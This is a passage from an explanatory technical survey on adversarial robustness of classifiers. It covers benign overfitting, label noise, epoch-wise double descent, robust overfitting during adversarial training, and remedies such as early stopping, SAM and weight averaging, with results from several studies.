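Overfitting that does not hurt accuracy can still make a classifier easy to attack. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, every input is at distance 1 from the true rule's boundary. A typical new input is only about 0.49 from the trained classifier's boundary, because an attacker can also change the weak coordinates. With 100 million weak coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the test error is still practically zero, but that distance is only 0.08.

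Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. Whenever overfitting is benign for ordinary error, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is vulnerable to attack, even if the true function is robust. They also showed that, under certain conditions, no single strength of L2 regularization keeps both ordinary and adversarial error small.

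These results concern one particular solution, but Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting label noise can make any classifier vulnerable. They assume that most of the data lie in a limited number of balls, each containing inputs from a single class and a fair share of the data. If the training set is large enough, every ball probably contains a mislabelled training example. A classifier that fits all the labels gets that example wrong, so an attacker who can move an input by the diameter of a ball can make the classifier mislabel any input in that ball.

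For example, if 100 balls each contain 1% of the data and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough to give a 95% probability that every ball contains a mislabeled example. But the balls may have to be very large to contain many photographs, and a perturbation of that size would change an image beyond recognition. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. Networks can also lack robustness on clustered data with no wrong labels.

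*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem but limits its practical relevance. In its experiments, the kind of label errors people naturally make harmed robustness less than randomly assigned errors did.

Sanyal and colleagues also tracked the effect during training. They took one image of a zero and one of a one from MNIST, made 4,000 noisy copies of them, flipped some of the labels, and trained a four-layer network until it fitted every label. At some proportions of flipped labels, the test error stayed close to zero while the error under attack rose sharply.

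By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones, and the attack produced few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, the network had fitted all the images, and the attack produced many more. Most of these adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's last hidden layer, as expected if the attack works by moving an input towards a mislabelled image. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from training before the network reached perfect training accuracy, not after.

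The researchers suggest that adversarial training helps partly because it keeps networks from fitting wrong labels. When they assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But a random label is correct a tenth of the time, so about 8,100 of the 60,000 labels must have been wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

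### Loss of robustness without label noise

Interpolation can reduce robustness even if every label is correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved this for linear models with more features than training examples. The data leave many directions undetermined in such a model, and an attacker can exploit the model's mistakes in all of them.

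In their regression setting, the true function is linear with a weight vector of length 1, and the attacker may change an input by up to ε in any direction that doesn't affect the true value. Let A be the model's error along the true weight vector, and B the length of the part of its weights that points in other directions. The average squared error on new data is A² + B² without an attack, and

A² + (1 + ε²)B² + √(8ε²B²(A² + B²)/π)

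with one. The attack makes B more costly but not A.

Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the training data. With eight times as many features as examples, A is 0.875 and B² is about 0.11, so the error is 0.875 without an attack and 1.09 under an attack with ε = 0.4. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 in both cases, so it does worse than the fitted model without an attack but better under one. A suitable L2 penalty reduces B more than it increases A, so it improves robustness even though it doesn't lower the ordinary error.

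Donhauser and colleagues tested training past perfect accuracy more directly in a classification experiment. They used adversarial training on a linear classifier with 1,000 correctly labelled examples and 8,000 features, where an attacker could change each feature by up to 0.1. After the classifier reached perfect robust accuracy on the training set, its robust margin (the smallest margin under attack) kept growing, but its error on new data increased, with and without an attack.

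They attribute this to how the classifier enlarges its smallest margin. Only one coordinate determined the correct label, but the training examples were nearly perpendicular, so raising every example's margin required putting weight on many coordinates. An attack that changes every coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1, this sum is 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate and 10 if it is spread evenly over 100. The average margin fell as the smallest margin grew, a conflict Wu and Yu also found on MNIST.

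In this experiment, about 8% of the perturbed training examples crossed the true boundary and so had the wrong label. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that couldn't change the correct label, and the results were almost the same.

Flipping some training labels even improved robustness. With enough wrong labels, no classifier could fit the whole training set under attack, so training no longer ended at the max-margin solution. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen L2 penalty always worked better.

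Their theorems cover L2 regularization. For early stopping in classification, they rely on simulations and on an experiment in which small networks learned to tell ones from threes in a cleaned version of MNIST. Stopping early improved robust accuracy in that experiment too.

### More data and more epochs in regression

More training data usually reduce overfitting, but they can make an interpolating model less robust if the data are noisy. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves this for smooth functions with random noise in the training values. A model that fits these values exactly is off by the amount of the noise at each training input. An attacker can exploit this error by moving a new input onto the training input.

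With n training inputs in d dimensions, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs spread over a unit square. If the attacker can move an input at least that far, no interpolating model's error under attack approaches zero, however much data it has. More data place more noisy points within the attacker's reach, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In one simulation, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised an interpolating method's error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25, but lowered the error of a similar non-interpolating method from 0.19 to 0.12.

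They also trained a network to predict fuel economy, using 300 of the 392 cars in the dataset. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the error on new cars was lowest at epoch 30, while the error under attack was lowest earlier, at epoch 20.

| | Epoch 30 | Epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without an attack | 0.595 | 0.681 |
| Error when each input can change by 10% of its range | 1.313 | 3.042 |

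These are medians over 100 random splits of the data. The standard errors at epoch 1,000 are large (0.253 and 1.213), so the sizes of both increases are uncertain. With all seven predictors, the attacked error rose less relative to the ordinary error. Peng and Yang expected this because training points lie farther apart in more dimensions.

The network in this experiment predicts numbers, so there is no equivalent of perfect training accuracy. Its training error was still falling after epoch 30, so the harm began well before the network had fitted the data as closely as it could. For a classifier trained on clean labels, the best stopping point may be much later.

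### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Even when continued training raises the test error, training for much longer may lower it again. This is called epoch-wise double descent, and a similar double descent occurs as networks grow larger. Preetum Nakkiran and others first reported the epoch-wise form in deep networks in 2019. They found that it became more pronounced with more label noise, according to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026).

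*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows test error falling, rising and falling again as a five-layer convolutional network trains on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. It explains this pattern as the sum of two U-shaped curves, one for features the network learns quickly and one for features it learns slowly. Each curve falls as the network learns the signal, then rises as it fits noise. The total error can fall a second time if the slow features are still improving after the network has begun to overfit the fast ones.

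A simple model with one fast and one slow feature shows why long training may or may not pay off. The network learns the fast feature over about 10 epochs and the slow one over about 1,000. After t epochs, a feature with learning time τ contributes

S e^(−2t/τ) + N(1 − e^(−t/τ))²

to the test error, where S measures its signal and N its noise. The fast feature has S = 1 and N = 0.4, and the slow one has N = 0.05. The table compares a slow feature with a strong signal (S = 0.5) and one with a weak signal (S = 0.1).

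| Epoch | Test error, strong slow signal | Test error, weak slow signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Whether the slow signal is strong or weak, the model is worse at epoch 50 than at epoch 13. By epoch 10,000, it is far better than at epoch 13 if the signal is strong, but still worse if the signal is weak. Researchers would conclude that longer training causes overfitting if they compared only epochs 13 and 50, and the opposite if they compared only epochs 50 and 10,000.

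In real networks, long training sometimes helps and sometimes harms. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports experiments that varied the width of the networks and the share of random labels, averaged over ten runs each. Without added noise, the test error fell throughout training at every width, so stopping early had no benefit. In wide networks with about 2.5% to 5% random labels, the error rose for a while but was lowest at the end of training. With 10% random labels, the first minimum in the error was lower than the second, so stopping early gave the better network.

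The second descent also requires a large enough network. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks of different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Test error fell twice in the networks wide enough to fit the training set. In narrower networks, the training loss stopped falling and test error did not fall a second time during those epochs.

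## Why adversarially trained networks lose robustness when trained longer

Ordinary training rewards correct labels on unaltered inputs, so any robustness it produces is a by-product. Adversarial training makes robustness the objective, and long training harms it most clearly in this setting. Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on new images during adversarial training, usually by several percentage points on standard image datasets. It can begin before the network has fitted all the perturbed training images, so it isn't strictly an effect of training past perfect accuracy.

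### Training on the worst perturbation

For each training example, adversarial training looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. In symbols, it seeks the weights θ that minimize

sum over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack, usually PGD with ten steps of 2/255 per pixel and a total limit of 8/255. The training algorithm updates the weights once after these ten steps.

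For a linear classifier, the worst attack within Euclidean distance ε of an input lowers the output margin by ε times the length of the weight vector. With the weights (3, 4), the point (1, 1) has a margin of 7 and is 1.4 from the boundary. If ε is 1, the attack lowers the margin to 2, and multiplying the weights by 10 raises the attacked margin to 20. If ε is 1.5, the attacked margin is −0.5, and multiplying the weights by 10 makes it −5, which raises the loss from 0.97 to 5.0. Growing weights therefore lower the adversarial loss only on examples that are already more than ε from the boundary, and training has to move the boundary to lower it on the others.

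### The discovery of robust overfitting

In 2020, many practitioners trained networks for as long as they could, because doing so seldom hurt test performance in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that in adversarial training it reduces robustness. They trained networks on four datasets and measured accuracy under PGD throughout training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and at the end of training (averaged over the last five epochs).

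| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy, best → final | Plain accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel | 61.0 → 54.4 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| SVHN | 128/255 Euclidean | 74.8 → 73.6 | 92.8 → 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 56.8 → 48.6 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 Euclidean | 71.6 → 68.9 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 28.1 → 21.4 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
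| CIFAR-100 | 128/255 Euclidean | 43.2 → 37.5 | 62.5 → 60.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 37.3 → 14.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean (the paper gives conflicting sizes) | 37.0 → 5.2 | 59.9 → 36.8 |

Robust accuracy fell in all eight cases. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly in five of them, so someone who watched only that measure would often have missed the problem. The ImageNet declines are the largest but also the least typical, because Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had already trained. The final accuracy on ImageNet also varied widely from epoch to epoch.

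On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy jumped just after the first reduction and then declined for the rest of the run. To test whether the sudden drop caused the decline, they tried four smoother schedules: many small reductions over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine curve, and a cycle in which the rate rises and then falls. Robust overfitting appeared under all of them, and none reached as high a peak robust accuracy as the schedule with sudden drops. On SVHN, where training started with a smaller learning rate, the decline began before the first reduction.

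A larger network didn't prevent the decline either, although it was more robust throughout. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their Wide ResNet, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from a best of 58.2% to 51.2% at the end of training, compared with a fall from 56.8% to 48.6% at the original width.

Rice and colleagues' most influential finding was that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched most of the gains reported for newer methods. TRADES, then one of the best defences, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, under the same attack and with the same architecture. The published TRADES result also depended on early stopping, since robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when the researchers trained TRADES to the end.

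Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy overstates how accurate that checkpoint is, but the bias was small here. With a smaller network, ResNet18, the researchers instead chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images. That checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a fast one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Running a stronger attack on the training images reveals this failure, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images.

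### Whether the decline waits for a perfect fit

In the Wide ResNets that Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy began to decline before robust training accuracy reached 100%. At every width they tried, the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy made more errors on perturbed training images than the final network did, so it must have been making some, though they don't report how many.

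These experiments show that fitting the last perturbed examples is harmful, but they don't show what happens after the network has fitted all of them. The clearest evidence about that comes from Donhauser and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier whose errors on new data increased after it reached perfect robust accuracy on the training set.

### Why this is compatible with growing margins

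Ordinary training can make a network more robust after it reaches perfect accuracy, even though longer adversarial training makes a network less robust. The two kinds of network start from very different levels of robustness. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues attacked at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 0%, so they had no robustness to lose at that perturbation size. The overfitted, adversarially trained network of Rice and colleagues still classified 48.6% of the attacked images correctly. Most gains from ordinary training, including delayed robustness, were also measured with much smaller perturbations or in networks without batch normalization.

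The margin theorems describe the training set, and adversarial training doesn't contradict them there. While robust accuracy on test images falls, the network classifies more and more of the perturbed training images correctly. But the distance gained on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones, as had been assumed.

That assumption is harder to satisfy in adversarial training because the classifier has to predict each training point's label everywhere within ε of the point, not just at the point itself. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, every input's correct label is +1, and one training point, at 5, is wrongly labeled −1. An ordinary classifier can fit this label by predicting −1 only between 4.99 and 5.01. With ε = 0.4, an adversarially trained classifier has to predict −1 from 4.6 to 5.4. An attacker who can move new inputs by up to 0.4 can then fool it on any input from 4.2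 to 5.8, a range about twice as wide as the ordinary classifier's vulnerable range.

Photographs usually lie much farther apart than such perturbations can reach, so memorizing one image probably hurts predictions on others through features they share. The example still shows why the same wrong or unusual label can do more harm under adversarial training than under standard training.

The training set is also small for this task. Rice and colleagues note that Ludwig Schmidt and others argued in 2018 that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. Late in training, the decision boundary depends increasingly on a few difficult images, as it does in ordinary training. The attack reduces those images' margins further.

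### Memorized examples and ambiguous labels

One proposed cause of robust overfitting is that the network memorizes accidental details of difficult training images, which an attacker can then exploit. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust checkpoint of a run with the last one. The test images that lost their robustness between the two were still classified correctly without an attack, so the decision boundary had moved closer to them. This fits the memorization explanation, but other causes could move the boundary in the same way.

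Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, proposed that the perturbations themselves create label noise. A perturbed picture of a cat may look slightly more like a dog, but adversarial training still labels it a cat with complete certainty. If the correct label for a group of perturbed images is "cat" 90% of the time and something else 10% of the time, labelling them all as cats is equivalent to getting 10% of the labels wrong.

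They proved a lower bound on this noise for perturbations that an ideal classifier would generate. Its main term is proportional to

ε × (1 − q),

where ε is the perturbation size and q is the average probability that the original images' labels are correct. The bound therefore predicts more overfitting with larger perturbations and with more ambiguous images.

Experimental results are consistent with both predictions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is milder when each pixel can change by at most 2/255 than when the limit is larger. Dong and colleagues ranked training images by the probability that a group of networks gave to their labels, and found that robust overfitting depended on how highly the training images ranked. But high-ranking images are probably less ambiguous and easier to learn, so this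 experiment can't separate the effect of label noise from that of memorizing difficult examples.

To separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the adversarial training process, they also perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, the new network's test error rose markedly during training. It didn't rise when they trained on the original images or on images with random noise, even noise as large as 80/255. Adversarial perturbations can therefore cause overfitting even when they stay fixed during training, though the effect may be weaker at the usual size of 8/255.

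If label noise is responsible, robust test error should eventually fall again, as test error often does when ordinary training continues on noisy labels. Rice and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting and double descent were separate phenomena, but they trained for at most 500 epochs. Dong and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and trained for much longer. In a large network, the robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network, it fell and then rose but did not fall again, and in a small one it fell throughout.

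They also replaced the assigned labels with estimates of the correct probabilities. To get these estimates, they trained one network adversarially, softened its predictions, and mixed them with the original labels in a proportion chosen on held-out data. They then trained a second network on the mixed labels. The gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, measured with AutoAttack, shrank from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.04 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100.

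This is strong evidence that the labels matter, but it doesn't show that their errors explain the whole effect. When labels give some probability to every class, the cross-entropy loss has its minimum at finite scores, so reducing the loss no longer requires ever-larger output margins. The new labels could therefore reduce overfitting even if the old ones had been correct.

### Sharp minima

A third explanation is that long adversarial training leads to sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. The main evidence is that methods that seek flatter minima also reduce robust overfitting. One of them, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, so each step takes two gradient computations.

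*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) compared SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. With SGD, a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 37.2% at the last. With SAM, the corresponding figures were 46.1% and 46.2%.

SAM compared less favourably with SGD in a vision transformer than in the Wide ResNet. It again prevented the decline, but the final network classified only 51.9% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 71.6% under SGD. Its best robust accuracy was also lower, at 28.1% compared with 31.0%. SAM may have prevented overfitting in the transformer simply because the network learned less. SAM's success in the Wide ResNet is consistent with the sharp-minima explanation, but it doesn't show whether sharpness causes the loss of robustness or merely accompanies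 memorization.

### When adversarial training can fit noise safely

In theory, an adversarially trained network can fit every perturbed training example, including those with wrong labels, and still be almost as robust as possible on new data. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) proved this in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* for two-layer networks in which training changes only the first layer. Each input is a fixed vector μ or −μ, depending on the correct label, plus random noise. A small share of the training labels may be wrong. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to α, where α is at most the length of μ.

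The number of dimensions d must be much larger than the number of training examples n. Specifically, d has to be at least a constant times the larger of

n‖μ‖² and n²(ln(n/δ) + α²),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The training algorithm also needs small initial weights and small steps. Under these conditions, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero, and the error on new, unperturbed inputs is close to the share of wrong labels, which is about the best possible. If α is small enough, the same holds for the error under attack.

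This is consistent with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues that fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable, because the theorem requires mislabelled training examples within the attacker's reach of most new inputs. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, two examples are typically a distance of order √d apart, while the attacker can move an input by at most about √(d/n). The attacker therefore can't move an input near a mislabelled example, so the network can fit that example without making other inputs vulnerable.

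Image datasets are far from meeting the theorem's condition on the input dimension d. Even if the constant were 1, the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would allow only about 20 training examples at a failure probability of 1%, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The theorem shows that fitting noisy data doesn't always destroy robustness, but it doesn't predict that long adversarial training will preserve robustness on photographs.

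### When the optimizer and the attacker use different norms

The harm also depends on how the size of the attacker's changes is measured. If the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the attack brings every training point closer to a linear classifier's boundary by ε. The attack therefore doesn't change which direction has the largest margin, and as gradient descent approaches that direction, the smallest change needed to misclassify a training point grows.

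If the attacker can instead change each coordinate by up to ε, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The most robust classifier is then the one with the largest margin for a fixed sum of absolute weights. Gradient descent still tends towards the classifier with the largest margin after the attack for a fixed Euclidean length of the weight vector, and the two classifiers can be very different.

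Suppose the only training point has the label +1, a first coordinate of 1 and 99 other coordinates of 0.5. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each coordinate, so gradient descent ends up with weights proportional to 0.9 for the first coordinate and 0.4 for each of the others.

| Classifier | Attacked margin divided by the length of the weights | Change per coordinate needed to flip the label |
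|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.4 (gradient descent) | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| First coordinate only | 0.9 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent moves toward the classifier that spreads its weight, as it did in the linear experiment by Donhauser and colleagues, even though the other classifier withstands input changes almost twice as large.

Nikolaos Tsilivis and others found in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) that both the optimization algorithm and the architecture can make a classifier less robust through this mismatch. For example, the linear classifier with weights u² − v² that Lyu and colleagues studied is better matched late in training to an attacker who changes each coordinate separately.

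The right norm for a deep network is less clear. Yan and colleagues tested Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal. They proved that with weight decay λ, Muon keeps each layer's spectral norm below about 1/λ, or below its starting value if that is larger. With λ = 0.0005, as in their experiments, the limit is 2,000 per layer, so two layers could still magnify a change four million times. This guarantee is too weak to explain any robustness. Robust overfitting also persisted with Muon, as robust accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.8% for the Wide ResNet and from 30.4% to 19.9% for the vision transformer.

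### Remedies

Rice and colleagues compared several standard remedies for overfitting with early stopping on a ResNet18. Early stopping gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%. At the end of training, masking a random square in each training image (cutout) gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images (mixup) gave 50.9%, and penalizing the absolute size of the weights gave 47.0%. Stronger weight decay also did worse than early stopping.

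Extra data helped more. The researchers added 500,000 unlabelled images and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy then did not decline steadily, but it varied by almost 10 percentage points between epochs. It averaged 52.9% at the end of training, while the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, far above the result of early stopping alone. Synthetic images similarly helped the Lipschitz-limited networks of Hu and colleagues.

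Weight averaging prevents late updates from moving the network far. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averages the current weights with the previous average after every epoch and continues training from the result. After epoch n, the previous average makes up (n + 1)/(n + 10) of the new one. This share rises from 18% after the first epoch to 93% after epoch 120, so the network changes quickly at first and slowly later. The method also adds a loss term that keeps the relative sizes of the network's scores similar for clean and perturbed images.

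*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead changes the optimization problem by giving the attack and the network separate objectives. The best and last checkpoints then perform similarly. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports almost no gap between the two checkpoints for two other recent methods, ReBAT and RPAT++.

The next table compares the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel. The ResNet18 results were measured with AutoAttack. Training settings differ between studies, so the gaps between best and last checkpoints are easier to compare than the accuracies.

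| Training method | Network | Best | Last | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | ResNet18 | 46.33% | 41.36% | 4.97 | Liu and colleagues |
| TRADES | ResNet18 | 48.04% | 46.80% | 1.24 | Liu and colleagues |
| Weight averaging with the added loss term | ResNet18 | 48.80% | 47.97% | 0.83 | Liu and colleagues |
| Corrected labels | ResNet18 | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 | Dong and colleagues |
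| ReBAT | ResNet18 | 50.72% | 50.70% | 0.02 | *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* |
| RPAT++ | ResNet18 | 51.00% | 50.71% | 0.29 | *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* |
| Plain adversarial training | Wide ResNet | 44.11% | 37.23% | 6.88 | Yan and colleagues |
| SAM | Wide ResNet | 46.08% | 46.20% | −0.12 | Yan and colleagues |

With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the differences among the smallest gaps mean little. The best recent methods have practically eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, while plain adversarial training still loses five to seven points. Even with these methods, the last checkpoint is at most about as robust as the best one, so the extra epochs don't improve robustness.

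The problem is larger on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs against two kinds of perturbation, one that limits the change to each pixel and one that limits the sum of all the changes. Under SGD, the best of the three optimizers they tried there, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks fell from 20.2% at the best checkpoint to 7.8% at the last. They did little tuning and tested only 2,000 images, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error.
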